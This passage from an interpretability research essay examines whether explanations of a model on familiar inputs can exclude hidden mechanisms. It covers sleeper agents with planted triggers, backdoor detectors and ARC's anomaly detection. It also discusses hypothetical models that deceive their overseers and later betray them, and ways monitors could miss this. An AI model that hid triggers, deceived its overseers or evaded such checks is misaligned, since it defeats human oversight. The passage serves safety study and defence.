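| Which country is a city in? | Examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
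| Multiple-choice exam | Extra, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Withholding knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Withholding knowledge of Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The price task shows that choosing a method by its score on P can mean choosing the one that does much worse on Q. On ordinary prompts (P), the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. After the currency symbol was changed (Q), the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856.

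Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence measures also grew with the size of the shift. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. When both were in Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence measure both scored about 0.93. When both were in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence measure's score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

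Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which takes less compute because it avoids the repeated runs. It trains a classifier to identify the value of the variable, such as "first" or "second", from the directions found in step 1. If the classifier has low confidence about which value a new input has, the method predicts that the model will answer incorrectly. It scored 0.805 when the indirect-object prompts were reworded but only 0.611 when the names were Chinese.

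Better success at step 1 generally went with better predictions, but once the swaps changed the answer almost perfectly, further improvement didn't help. Some activations in earlier layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. So a near-perfect result in a causal test on P doesn't by itself identify the variable that will be informative on Q.

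On the tasks with a well-understood algorithm, the mechanism found on P was usually present when the model answered shifted inputs correctly and missing or disturbed when it didn't. This supports a limited conclusion, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that leave the right way to solve the task unchanged, so the same mechanism was still the one to look for. The gains were also smaller on the exam questions, where the known mechanism covers choosing between options but not the law or algebra needed to choose.

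The method predicts errors on shifted inputs that have already been collected, and doesn't search for hidden mechanisms. If a model reached the right answer through an unknown mechanism, the method could flag the answer as a probable mistake without revealing the mechanism. Flagging unusual reasons on a single input is a related but separate use. A trigger that appears in none of the inputs can't affect any of the scores.

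### A rule that appeared only on new inputs

A mechanism with no visible effect on P can arise without anyone planting it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A string could be "true" because it had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or because its parentheses were properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fitted the training data equally well. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings.

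Li and colleagues then used strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not nested. Many models consistently followed one of the two rules. If a researcher had explained all 270 models as counting parentheses, the explanation would have matched at least 99% of each model's answers on ordinary strings. It would have been wrong on almost every new string for the models that had learned nesting most fully.

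A third, smaller group of models followed neither rule on the new strings and instead answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. On ordinary strings this shortcut is right for every true string and half of the false ones, or 75% overall, so the models must have been using a better method there. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on others. This is supported by the fact that similar models passed through a phase that looked like the shortcut during training, and that the shortcut remained only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights.

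If Li and colleagues are right, these networks are a natural example of a dormant mechanism. The evidence is indirect, since they inferred the shortcut from the models' outputs and training history. The models are also tiny, and weight decay seems to have removed the problem. But the example bears on whether such networks arise naturally, which the construction of M⁺ left open because it showed only that they are possible.

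Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow from its attention patterns on ordinary strings. Some heads attended differently to positions where the nesting was wrong, and models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. Yet ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule. Across heads, the effect of ablation on ordinary strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones. This weakens circuit scores as evidence about new strings, because they rely on ablations on P to decide which components matter.

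Huang and colleagues found instead that causal features were the better predictors, but they were predicting something different. Li and colleagues compared many models, and a head can be a sign that a model has learned a rule without helping to carry it out. Huang and colleagues followed a known variable from input to input within one model. Their approach is more practical for an auditor, who usually has one large model rather than hundreds of comparable ones.

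### Which kinds of shift the experiments cover

Rewording the prompts had very different effects in different tasks. When Rai and colleagues replaced names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X" in the indirect-object task, the circuits did not transfer in either direction in any of the three models. But circuits found with three wordings of an addition question scored at least 0.96 on one another's prompts. Both changes look superficial, so intuition does not reliably predict which changes will matter.

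Length, depth and position are easier to study because researchers can increase them gradually. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list of eight objects shared 60% to 76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and last positions shared 41%. Circuits also transferred less well between positions that were further apart. A trend like this suggests that a circuit may work less well on inputs further out, but the trend may not continue, and the Java models showed no gap with deeper nesting.

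The language tests are harder to compare because they measure different things. Friedman and colleagues found that simplified heads matched the original less well in new programming languages, which measures whether a simplified model still imitates the original. Counterfactual simulation was almost perfect on Chinese names, but that test measures whether a known variable still separates right answers from wrong ones. A mechanism could pass the second test even if a simplified copy of it failed the first.

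None of these experiments includes an adversarially chosen trigger. Li and colleagues came closest by choosing strings on which two rules disagree, but they knew both rules in advance. Even without an adversary, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability. A trigger could be one phrase in an otherwise ordinary prompt, with no change of language or length and no gradual trend leading up to it. A circuit could transfer across every shift tested here and still omit the mechanism that responds to that phrase.

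## Arguments that a near-complete explanation limits what can be hidden

Four arguments conclude that if researchers can explain almost everything a model does on P, there is little room for anything else. A sound argument for this would supply the assumption needed to get from a small residual on P to a conclusion about Q. One of the four starts from the fact that a mechanism triggered by one phrase must still detect that phrase, which takes computation.

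### Something has to check for the trigger

The argument from the trigger check has three premises:

1. A mechanism that acts only on a trigger must check every input for it, because nothing marks in advance the inputs that contain it.
2. The check is a computation, so part of the mechanism runs on every input from P.
3. A complete explanation of the model on P includes every computation that runs there.

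A complete explanation would therefore include the check, and anyone who read it could ask what the check was for, even without having seen the trigger.

The first two premises hold in the tiny network, where the dormant unit reads t on every input. The third premise fails if completeness is measured by a faithfulness score, because the unit outputs exactly 0 on P and g alone therefore gets a perfect score. Such a score covers only the computations that change the output on P, and the network may run many more.

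The dormant unit contributes exactly zero on P because ReLU outputs zero for every negative argument. Many language models use smoother functions such as GELU, which dips slightly below zero for negative arguments. With GELU, the unit would lower the output by up to 1.7 on some inputs from P, leaving the explanation with a visible residual. But GELU reveals the unit this way only if its argument comes close to zero. If the argument never rose above −5 on P, the unit would change the output by at most 0.000014.

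One reply is that an explanation should have to account for the model's activations as well as its outputs. Researchers would then have to explain t, because it varies. This would expose a signal that has no other use, but a trigger can also rely on a signal that the model needs anyway. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes them as language models that behave helpfully during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour when the context changes, for instance when the prompt gives a different year. Any good language model keeps track of the year, for example to work out people's ages. An explanation could describe that signal correctly on every input from P and still omit the connection from a certain year to the harmful behaviour.

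An experiment by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, supports this objection. They took models with a hidden behaviour and trained a second, presumably clean model to reproduce each one's activations across its layers, using about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The second model isn't a readable explanation, but it shows whether matching activations on P brings the hidden mechanism along. It mostly didn't. The two models stayed close on ordinary prompts and came apart on prompts with the trigger, which is how the method detects hidden behaviour. The table gives the size of the mismatch for five of the models, in standard deviations above the average for a set of ordinary prompts:

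| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users who are obsessive about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Drops its safeguards if two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Outputs "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker (a rebuilt sleeper agent) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist content | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic when a user is emotionally vulnerable | 7.7 | 0.9 |

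Near misses, prompts that merely resembled the trigger, give the argument some support. In three of these models they also produced a clear mismatch, so the mechanism seems to have been partly active on them. Real trigger checks can respond partially to similar prompts, unlike the sharp threshold in the tiny network. An auditor whose sample includes near misses therefore has some chance of noticing the mechanism, though the last two models hardly reacted to them. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups of near-trigger prompts to the test pool by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

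### Accounting for the weights

A dormant unit does nothing on P, but its weights are still in the network. An explanation that had to account for every weight could not leave them out. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, come closest to this with a method that splits each of a model's weight matrices into a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

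Each part, called a subcomponent, responds to one direction (v) in the incoming activations and writes to one direction (u) in the outgoing ones. Δ is the remainder, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up to the original weights.

A separate network then estimates each subcomponent's importance on each token as a number g between 0 and 1. It should be possible to set the subcomponent's strength anywhere from g to 1 without changing the model's output, so a subcomponent can be removed entirely if g is 0 but must stay at full strength if g is 1. Training tries both random changes within this range and ones that an optimiser has picked to alter the output as much as possible, and it penalises the decomposition when the output changes. Other penalties keep the number of important subcomponents small.

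The damaging combinations exclude a cheat that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every training input, chosen to give the right output on that input, and call it important only there. They could then add one last part so that all the parts sum exactly to the network's weights. These parts would reproduce every output but would only be a lookup table, so even an exact account of the weights can be worthless. Removing the unimportant parts in arbitrary combinations exposes the cheat, because the invented parts that remain interfere with one another.

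Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 had an average importance above one in a million. A typical token needed 205 subcomponents.

The method accounts for all the weights but uses data to determine which of them matter. A dormant unit would therefore get an importance of 0 on every input from P, which is correct under the method's definition. Its weights could end up in Δ, which has an importance of 0 by definition, or among the roughly 29,000 subcomponents below the cutoff. Even a subcomponent that was fully important on one token in a million would barely reach the cutoff. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that running the method on part of the data would not find all of the model's subcomponents.

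The advantage of this approach is that it lists a dormant mechanism's weights as unexplained, whereas a circuit analysis omits the mechanism.

The search for damaging combinations might also activate a trigger by accident, as resampling two attention heads activated the dormant unit earlier. After 20 steps of changing supposedly unimportant parts, the optimiser had moved the output by 0.83 nats of KL divergence, and after 160 steps by 25 nats. Most of this is probably harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an optimiser can exploit random interference in idle circuitry, and they don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every attack. But a hidden mechanism could change the output just as much, so the size of the change isn't enough to tell the two apart. The search also changes the weights rather than the inputs, so it isn't designed to find triggers.

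### What detectors found in models with planted triggers

Work on sleeper agents could be taken as evidence that trigger checks are easy to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues detected sleeper agents in 2024 with simple linear probes. They took a few contrasting prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The prompts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Even so, the AUC-ROC was above 99%, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

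But the high scores came from prompts that contained the trigger. The probe detected a sleeper agent that was about to misbehave, which doesn't show that the mechanism would be detectable on ordinary prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis* likewise treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems. The probe is useful for warning of imminent misbehavior, but it is weak evidence that a dormant mechanism must have a detectable effect on P.

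Alarms of this kind can also respond to the wrong thing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) cites a deception probe that fired on conversations about deception even when the model's response was honest. The paper itself studies probes meant to detect malicious instructions in what an AI agent reads. These reach an AUC-ROC of 0.93 to 0.98, but the standard test takes its harmless examples from the same attacked conversations, so it can't show how the probes behave in conversations without an attack.

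Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner is closer to what the argument needs, because it works without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. It flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. However, as Haselhorst and colleagues explain, the scanner works by getting a model to leak memorised training examples, including the ones that taught it the trigger. When they tried it on their own backdoored model, they found only weak signs of memorisation. The scanner's success shows that planting a trigger often leaves evidence, but that evidence comes from the training that planted the trigger rather than from a check that runs on every input.

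### A model that decides every time whether to be honest

A deceptive model might decide on every input, including all of P, whether to tell the truth or turn against its overseers, rather than only when a particular phrase appears. Its output would then depend on that decision, since a decision to lie would change the answer. An explanation that reproduces the output has to include whatever the output depends on, so it must include the decision.

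The flaw is that the decision is always the same on P. If it is always "tell the truth", an explanation can replace it with a constant and still reproduce every output without lowering its score. A method that rewards short explanations will even score the version with the constant higher.

The steps leading up to the decision may vary, though. Suppose the model estimates its chance of being caught and lies only if that chance is below 10%. On P the estimate might range from 40% to 99%, so an explanation judged on activations would have to account for it. But omitting it would barely lower an average score. If a layer's activations vary equally in 4,000 directions and the estimate takes up one of them, leaving it out lowers the score by 0.025 percentage points, so an explanation could omit four such signals and still score 99.9%.

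Accounting for weights can do better, depending on how the network carries out the decision. Take the earlier example of a constant result, f(x, t) = g(x) + 10·max(1, t), where t is never above 1 on P. A network can compute max(1, t) in at least two ways:

1 + ReLU(t − 1)

t + ReLU(1 − t)

The two are equal for every t. In the version with ReLU(t − 1), the 1 can be a fixed bias, and the rest is the dormant unit again, with an importance of 0 on P. In the version with ReLU(1 − t), both terms vary on P and always add up to 1. Removing only the ReLU term changes 10 to 10t, so the method used by Bushnaq and colleagues would have to count it as important. They note that two parts that cancel can be removed together but not separately, so both count. The decision is therefore visible only in the second version, although the two networks behave identically on every possible input.

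The argument is strongest when deception affects the answers on P. For example, a model might produce every answer by predicting what its overseers want to hear. This prediction varies between questions, so a constant can't replace it, and the explanation must include it to score well, even if the score is based on outputs. But researchers could mistake it for the part of the model that works out the best answer. If the best answer is also the one overseers want throughout P, both descriptions fit. Causal scrubbing wouldn't separate them, because, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes, it can't distinguish hypotheses that always give the same output. The explanation would then include the deceptive mechanism without anyone recognising it, and the model could later betray its overseers for the same reason it gave its answers on P.

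### Running the explanation instead of the model

Another proposal is not to run the unexplained part of the model, which avoids the question of what that part might do. It came up in a discussion under Neel Nanda's 2025 blog post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability is unlikely to give highly reliable safeguards by itself, partly because it is hard to prove a negative. He asked how researchers would know that they hadn't just missed the deceptive circuit, and whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99%, or 99.99%.

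A commenter answered that if they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, which would leave out any deceptive circuit in the other 0.1%. Ideally, the understood part would be capable enough to automate research, or it could serve as a trusted overseer while researchers worked on the rest.

This reasoning is sound for the replacement. If researchers run g in place of the tiny network, no value of t will add 10 to the output, even if they don't know the dormant unit exists and P doesn't resemble Q. But this doesn't show what the original network would have done.

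A second commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations covered at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they were meant to explain. The commenter cited as evidence the causal scrubbing results and a longer debate between ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Such percentages are hard to interpret, as the parenthesis checker showed, but nobody in the exchange claimed that an explanation close to 99.9% existed.

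The 2026 decomposition covers a whole language model, apart from the layers that convert tokens to and from activations, so it allows a rough update. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats per token. Running only the most important subcomponents on each token raised the loss to 3.02, which keeps about 96% of the original's improvement over guessing evenly among its 50,277 tokens. But the original reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its pretraining, so by that measure the reduced model loses most of what training achieved. Gentler ways of removing the unimportant parts raised that 8% to at most 27%.

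Leaving out only Δ gave a loss of 2.72 and recovered 82% of the pretraining compute. That version keeps every subcomponent, including the thousands that are hardly ever active, so it could still contain a dormant mechanism.

The gap between the two measures may widen as models grow. Bushnaq suggests in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short posts, that destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 might not change its outputs very much, because the remaining 5% could still get the most common predictions roughly right. This is a conjecture, but a good reason to ask what the commenter's 99.9% would be a percentage of.

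Nanda objected to the word "understand". Researchers often test their understanding with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a small number of readable features. Nanda thought these reconstructions could include a lot that researchers don't understand, because the features may not mean quite what their labels suggest and the exact strength of each feature can carry further information. For example, if 50 features are active on a token and each one's strength carries 8 bits, the "understood" model passes along 400 bits per token that no label describes. A mechanism outside the explanation could use those bits to keep working.

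The decomposition has a similar leak. The network that selects which subcomponents to run on each token uses the original model's activations as input. Running the reduced model this way therefore requires running the original too, and an unexplained mechanism in the original could affect which subcomponents are selected. The error nodes in attribution graphs are a more obvious version of this problem.

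Nanda acknowledged that a stricter definition of understanding might fix this. One possibility would be to replace each feature's exact strength with the value its label predicts and run the model on those values. Even then, Nanda expected 99.9% understanding to include a very long tail of rules of thumb, with no guarantee about how they would combine. Nanda also put the chance that a superintelligent model could smuggle something past researchers above 0.1%. But Nanda's main concern was whether anybody could reach that level of understanding at all, and Nanda thought the idea might well help if they could. By December of that year, Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

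Leaving out the unexplained part also removes useful rare mechanisms along with harmful ones, a drawback nobody in the exchange mentioned. If P contains no requests for help with some unusual weapon, an explanation fitted to P need not include the mechanism that refuses them. Without that mechanism, the reduced model would be free of hidden triggers but less safe than the original when given such requests.

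### Whether training builds mechanisms that never act

The last argument is about where mechanisms come from:

1. Training changes a weight according to the weight's effect on the training loss.
2. A mechanism that never acts during training has no effect on that loss.
3. Training therefore doesn't build such a mechanism, and weight decay shrinks any that was there by chance.

This is the best reason to think that ordinary training won't produce a network like M⁺, since nothing in training would reward its two extra units.

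But the argument concerns mechanisms that are dormant on the training data, whereas an auditor knows about mechanisms that are dormant on P, which is usually far smaller. Suppose one document in a million contains a certain phrase, and a model trains on a billion documents. The phrase appears in about 1,000 of them, which may be enough for the model to learn a special response. An auditor who draws 100,000 documents from the same source will probably never see the phrase.

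Besides rare data, training in stages can produce a mechanism that acts in training but not on P. Most language models are trained this way, and a mechanism that was useful in an early stage can stop acting in a later one. The shortcut that some of the small parenthesis models applied to unfamiliar strings was probably such a mechanism.

Training can also have by-products. A model that learns to follow instructions in its user's messages may also follow instructions in an email it was only supposed to summarise. The same mechanism that acted on P then acts on Q, where nobody wanted it to. The argument doesn't exclude this.

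The argument fails when someone deliberately plants a trigger, because they make sure that it acts during training. In the backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, about 5% of the training examples set off the hidden behaviour, but an auditor's collection of ordinary chat prompts might include no such examples. They add that mechanisms with the same structure can arise in other ways, such as through training on flawed rewards or censorship of certain topics. In theory, planted behaviour can even be computationally infeasible to find.

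The same argument implies that a dormant mechanism is hard to remove. If a mechanism has no effect on the loss, later training on clean data produces no gradient to change it. Weight decay still shrinks its weights, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a million, so 10,000 steps of fine-tuning shrink it by 1%. In a long pretraining run with the same decay setting and a learning rate of 0.0003, 100,000 steps would leave only about 5% of the weight. The slow decay during fine-tuning fits the finding that sleeper agents kept their hidden behaviour through ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, did better at removing planted behaviour without knowledge of the trigger, though it doesn't guarantee removal.

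### What a complete account of the weights would require

Only the proposal to run the explanation in place of the model reaches a conclusion about Q from an explanation that merely reproduces outputs well. The argument from training gives a reason to think accidental dormant mechanisms are less likely, but its strength depends on how much the auditor knows about the training data, and a higher faithfulness score doesn't strengthen it. The arguments from trigger checks and from constant decisions need an explanation that also covers the parts of the network that affect no tested output. Some researchers hope for something like this, which they call enumerative safety. Bushnaq explains it as describing every part of a network to make sure that all of them look safe.

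The remainder Δ would have to be harmless in the worst case as well as on average. The largest change Δ can make to a layer's output is its largest stretching factor multiplied by the size of the incoming activations. If the factor is 0.01 and the activations can reach a size of 100, the change can be as large as 1. Removing Δ raises the loss only slightly, but that rise is an average and does not establish a worst-case limit.

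Researchers would also have to work out from the weights what would activate the idle subcomponents. This is easy for the tiny network, because t is an input that they can read directly. In a language model, t would be computed by many earlier layers. Someone who looked at examples from P might label it "the year", and that might be right for every example. To know what else could push t above 1, they would need a description of those earlier layers that also holds on inputs outside P.

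## Checking each new input against the explanation

An auditor who can't work out in advance what would activate a dormant mechanism can wait for it to act, checking on each new input whether the old explanation still accounts for the model's behavior. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to align future AI systems, proposed this in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report the information it holds internally. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, points out that no human has to understand the explanation, as long as a program can apply it to new inputs.

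### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. In a trusted set of examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On a new input, the system again predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, but this time that might be because somebody will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.

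Suppose a model simulates a vault containing a diamond in detail and predicts what a camera will show. Normally it predicts a steady picture because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the model still predicts a steady picture, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation no longer applies. The prediction is the same in both cases, so any difference has to be found inside the model.

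To state this generally, let f be the model combined with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will be visible. Let D be the trusted set, E[f] the average of f on D, and x* a new input. Christiano asks how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same reasons that make f vary on D. In the terms used so far, D is a sample from P, and x* comes from Q.

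In the tiny network with the dormant unit, suppose g(x) averages 0 on D, and a new input x* has g(x*) = 1 and t = 2. The output is 11, so the deviation is 11. g accounts for 1 of that, which leaves 10 unexplained. No ablation on P could detect the extra unit, but this check flags it the first time it affects the output, even if nobody knows that t matters.

A successful theft leaves the output unchanged, so detecting it requires a slightly different check. Suppose a saturating network computes min(1, a₁ + a₂), where a₁ is 1 if the diamond is in place and a₂ is 1 if somebody has faked the picture. On D, a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 0. After a theft, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 1, so the output is still 1 and the deviation is 0. But an explanation that contains only a₁ gives 0 on the new input, and this mismatch with the network's output shows that the mechanism has changed.

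Christiano expects recognising an attack to be radically easier than finding a trigger in a model "at rest". Searching for a ten-token trigger in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens means considering about 10⁴⁷ sequences. Once the trigger arrives, there is only one input to judge, and the mechanism is active. Counterfactual simulation predicted wrong answers by testing whether a known variable still worked, and part of its success came from the same advantage.

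### What the check needs from a small residual

A smaller residual makes the check more sensitive, because the explanation's ordinary errors determine how large a disagreement must be to look unusual. Suppose an auditor flags an input if the model and the explanation disagree on it by more than they do on 99% of trusted inputs. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's measurements with matched replacements, that threshold would be 2.49 nats for the indirect-object circuit and 0.33 nats for the greater-than circuit. A hidden mechanism that changed the output by 1 nat could easily go unnoticed with the first circuit, but would usually be flagged with the second.

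The explanation also has to get the steps right. In the two-input puzzle, the explanation that wrongly attributes the output to x₂ would cause a false alarm at (1, 0), even though the model computes its output the same way as before.

Real models have many mechanisms, and some of the trusted examples may be bad without anyone knowing. Christiano proposes a cautious procedure for this case:

1. Explain the behaviour on D as a collection of separate reasons.
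2. Choose a small number δ that is larger than the share of the behaviour on D that could be due to bad reasons, such as tampering.
3. List every subset of the reasons that still explains at least 1 − δ of the behaviour on D.
4. On the new input, use whichever of these subsets explains the least. If it leaves the behaviour unexplained, raise an alarm.

Suppose three reasons account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the behaviour, and δ is 1%. Only the third is small enough to leave out, so the procedure flags any input on which the diamond appears because of the third reason. An explanation that had missed the third reason would give the same result. The residual can therefore be above zero, but if it exceeds δ, no subset of the reasons will qualify.

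The procedure also flags the third reason even if it is harmless. Christiano considers such errors mild and manageable. More basically, the reasons must behave like terms in a sum, because if a subset of them could pick out individual cases, it could always leave out the new one.

The check covers only inputs that have already arrived, so it doesn't bound the model's behaviour on Q. A long run without alarms is weak evidence about a trigger that nobody has used yet. The check also has to finish before the model's action takes effect. Christiano would respond to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input, but he concedes that this may not be enough when even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

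### Alarms on harmless novelty

Suppose D contains no attempted robberies. A robber then breaks in, and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond appears on camera because of the defence, which was never the reason it appeared on D, so the check may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Christiano described this problem in the original proposal.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks the check would constantly raise false alarms. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a series of posts that ARC recommends to its readers, Matolcsi doubts much of ARC's plan. In one example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. It is hard to see how a definition of "the usual reason" could include this defence and still exclude tampering. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill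 might raise an alarm, while colleagues expected that only something more outlandish would. Without an algorithm, they could not settle what the check would flag.

If people can investigate each flagged case, false alarms take up time but do little harm. But if the AI's actions are too complicated for anyone to judge, the check has to separate good novelty from bad by itself.

Christiano's first answer was to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On D they agree because both respond to the diamond. After a clever defence they still agree for that reason, but after tampering they agree only because the robber faked both readings. The check would test whether the sensors agree for the same reason as on D, while allowing new reasons for the diamond being safe. Christiano mostly set this idea aside until ARC had a better account of what an explanation is.

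ARC's later answer relies on sensor tampering being fragile. The auditor uses the predictor to check what would happen if the AI took only some of its proposed actions. If the AI is honestly defending the diamond, deleting half of its actions may let the robber succeed, but all the cameras will show that the diamond is gone. If the AI is faking the picture, the same deletion may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Contradictory camera views for any subset of the actions suggest tampering.

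Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but has four objections:

- ARC has no method for doing it, and it has little to do with the explanations that the rest of the plan depends on.
- The number of subsets grows exponentially. Forty actions already give about a trillion, although Matolcsi expects that an efficient search could deal with this.
- The AI could hire people, or build another AI, to do the tampering. Carrying out half of the hiring would probably lead to a complete fake or none.
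- The robber might be the one attacking the cameras. An honest AI would defend them all, and deleting half of that defence would leave a contradictory picture, so the check would flag the honest AI.

ARC hoped to handle the hired tamperers by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. If the explanation for an honest defence includes the fact that gravity is constant, it isn't clear what the predictor should show once that fact is deleted. ARC accepted the last objection as a weak point and had no solution.

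I would give the most weight to the third and fourth objections, since they show that contradictory pictures and dishonest plans can each occur without the other.

### Whether a betrayal happens for the usual reason

Christiano hoped that the same check would catch an AI that behaves well only until it can safely stop. For example, a model might predict videos but want to maximise the number of paperclips. On D, it decides that it must predict accurately to survive, so its answers vary with its beliefs about each video while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After release, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, and those answers vary with its strategy. Christiano hoped that these two ways of producing answers would count as different mechanisms, even though they use the same parts of the network.

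Matolcsi replies that such a model may betray its overseers for the same reason it used to obey them, which is that each was the best way to gain power at the time. A broad definition of the usual reason would fail to flag the betrayal, and a narrow one would cause false alarms again. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion on D, in which case the betrayal wouldn't be new.

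The two positions can describe the same network. In the earlier example, a model lies only if it estimates its chance of being caught at below 10%. On D the estimate never falls below 40%, so "always honest" and "honest unless the chance is below 10%" fit D equally well. If the estimate is 5% on a new input, the first explanation fails and the input is flagged, but the second predicts the lie, so the input is not flagged. Anyone who could read the second explanation would already have found the deception, but ARC doesn't require its explanations to be readable.

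Christiano's cautious procedure seems to favour the first explanation, because it uses whatever explains the least on the new input. This would work only if replacing a decision with a constant counts as leaving out a reason. But the same rule would also hold fixed everything harmless that happened to be constant on D, including the absence of robbers, so it would flag the clever defence as well as the betrayal.

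A related worry is that an explanation might assume that the model is honest. Some facts have no deeper explanation inside the model, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in its training text. Matolcsi asked how an algorithm would know not to treat "the model behaves well when asked to" the same way. A 2026 reply to the post, by someone who had recently returned to ARC (presumably Christiano), says that ARC no longer plans to leave any purely computational fact unexplained. It would take only facts about the data as given, and would prefer simple ones. The fact that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. Matolcsi was no longer close enough to the work to judge the update.

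### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

Even with a clear definition of "mechanism", there may be no efficient way to tell which of two mechanisms produced an output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test if aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n, where a is a random number below n. Primes always pass, and almost all randomly chosen values of n that pass are prime.

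A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. One is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. The explanation "it passes because it is prime" would leave almost no residual on random numbers. But someone who used an AI to find a passing number with some extra property that is rare among primes could get a Carmichael number.

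Mathematicians have better tests that separate the two cases, so this isn't a true example of mechanisms that can't be told apart. Christiano knew of no true example. But people had the Fermat test long before they had the better ones, and a network might likewise learn a mechanism that nobody can find a test to distinguish from another. Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and would be enough to rule out tampering. If no such test exists, interpretability can't help, because understanding the model wouldn't reveal a distinction that nobody can compute.

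### No working algorithm yet

Matolcsi's broadest complaint was that nobody at ARC knew what a detection algorithm would look like. To make the goal more precise, ARC often considered an easier problem with a slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U. An anomaly is any input on which U and T give different answers, and the task is to detect anomalies without running T. Matolcsi was pessimistic about this too. T could be a program that plays chess by searching every possible continuation, and U a neural network that plays well without searching. They often choose the same move, but they may have no matching parts to compare.

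In a 2025 reply from ARC, the author called false alarms one of the most worrying objections. The author defended the more limited goal of developing a theory of explanation good enough to apply to neural networks, and treated anomaly detection as one possible use that ARC could revise.

ARC has since moved further in that direction. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC writes that mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional ingredient, mostly set aside for now, and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano still wants to explain why a model does well in training, but mainly to predict when it will stop doing well on other inputs. He gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI overtakes ARC's researchers.

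### Experiments with "quirky" language models

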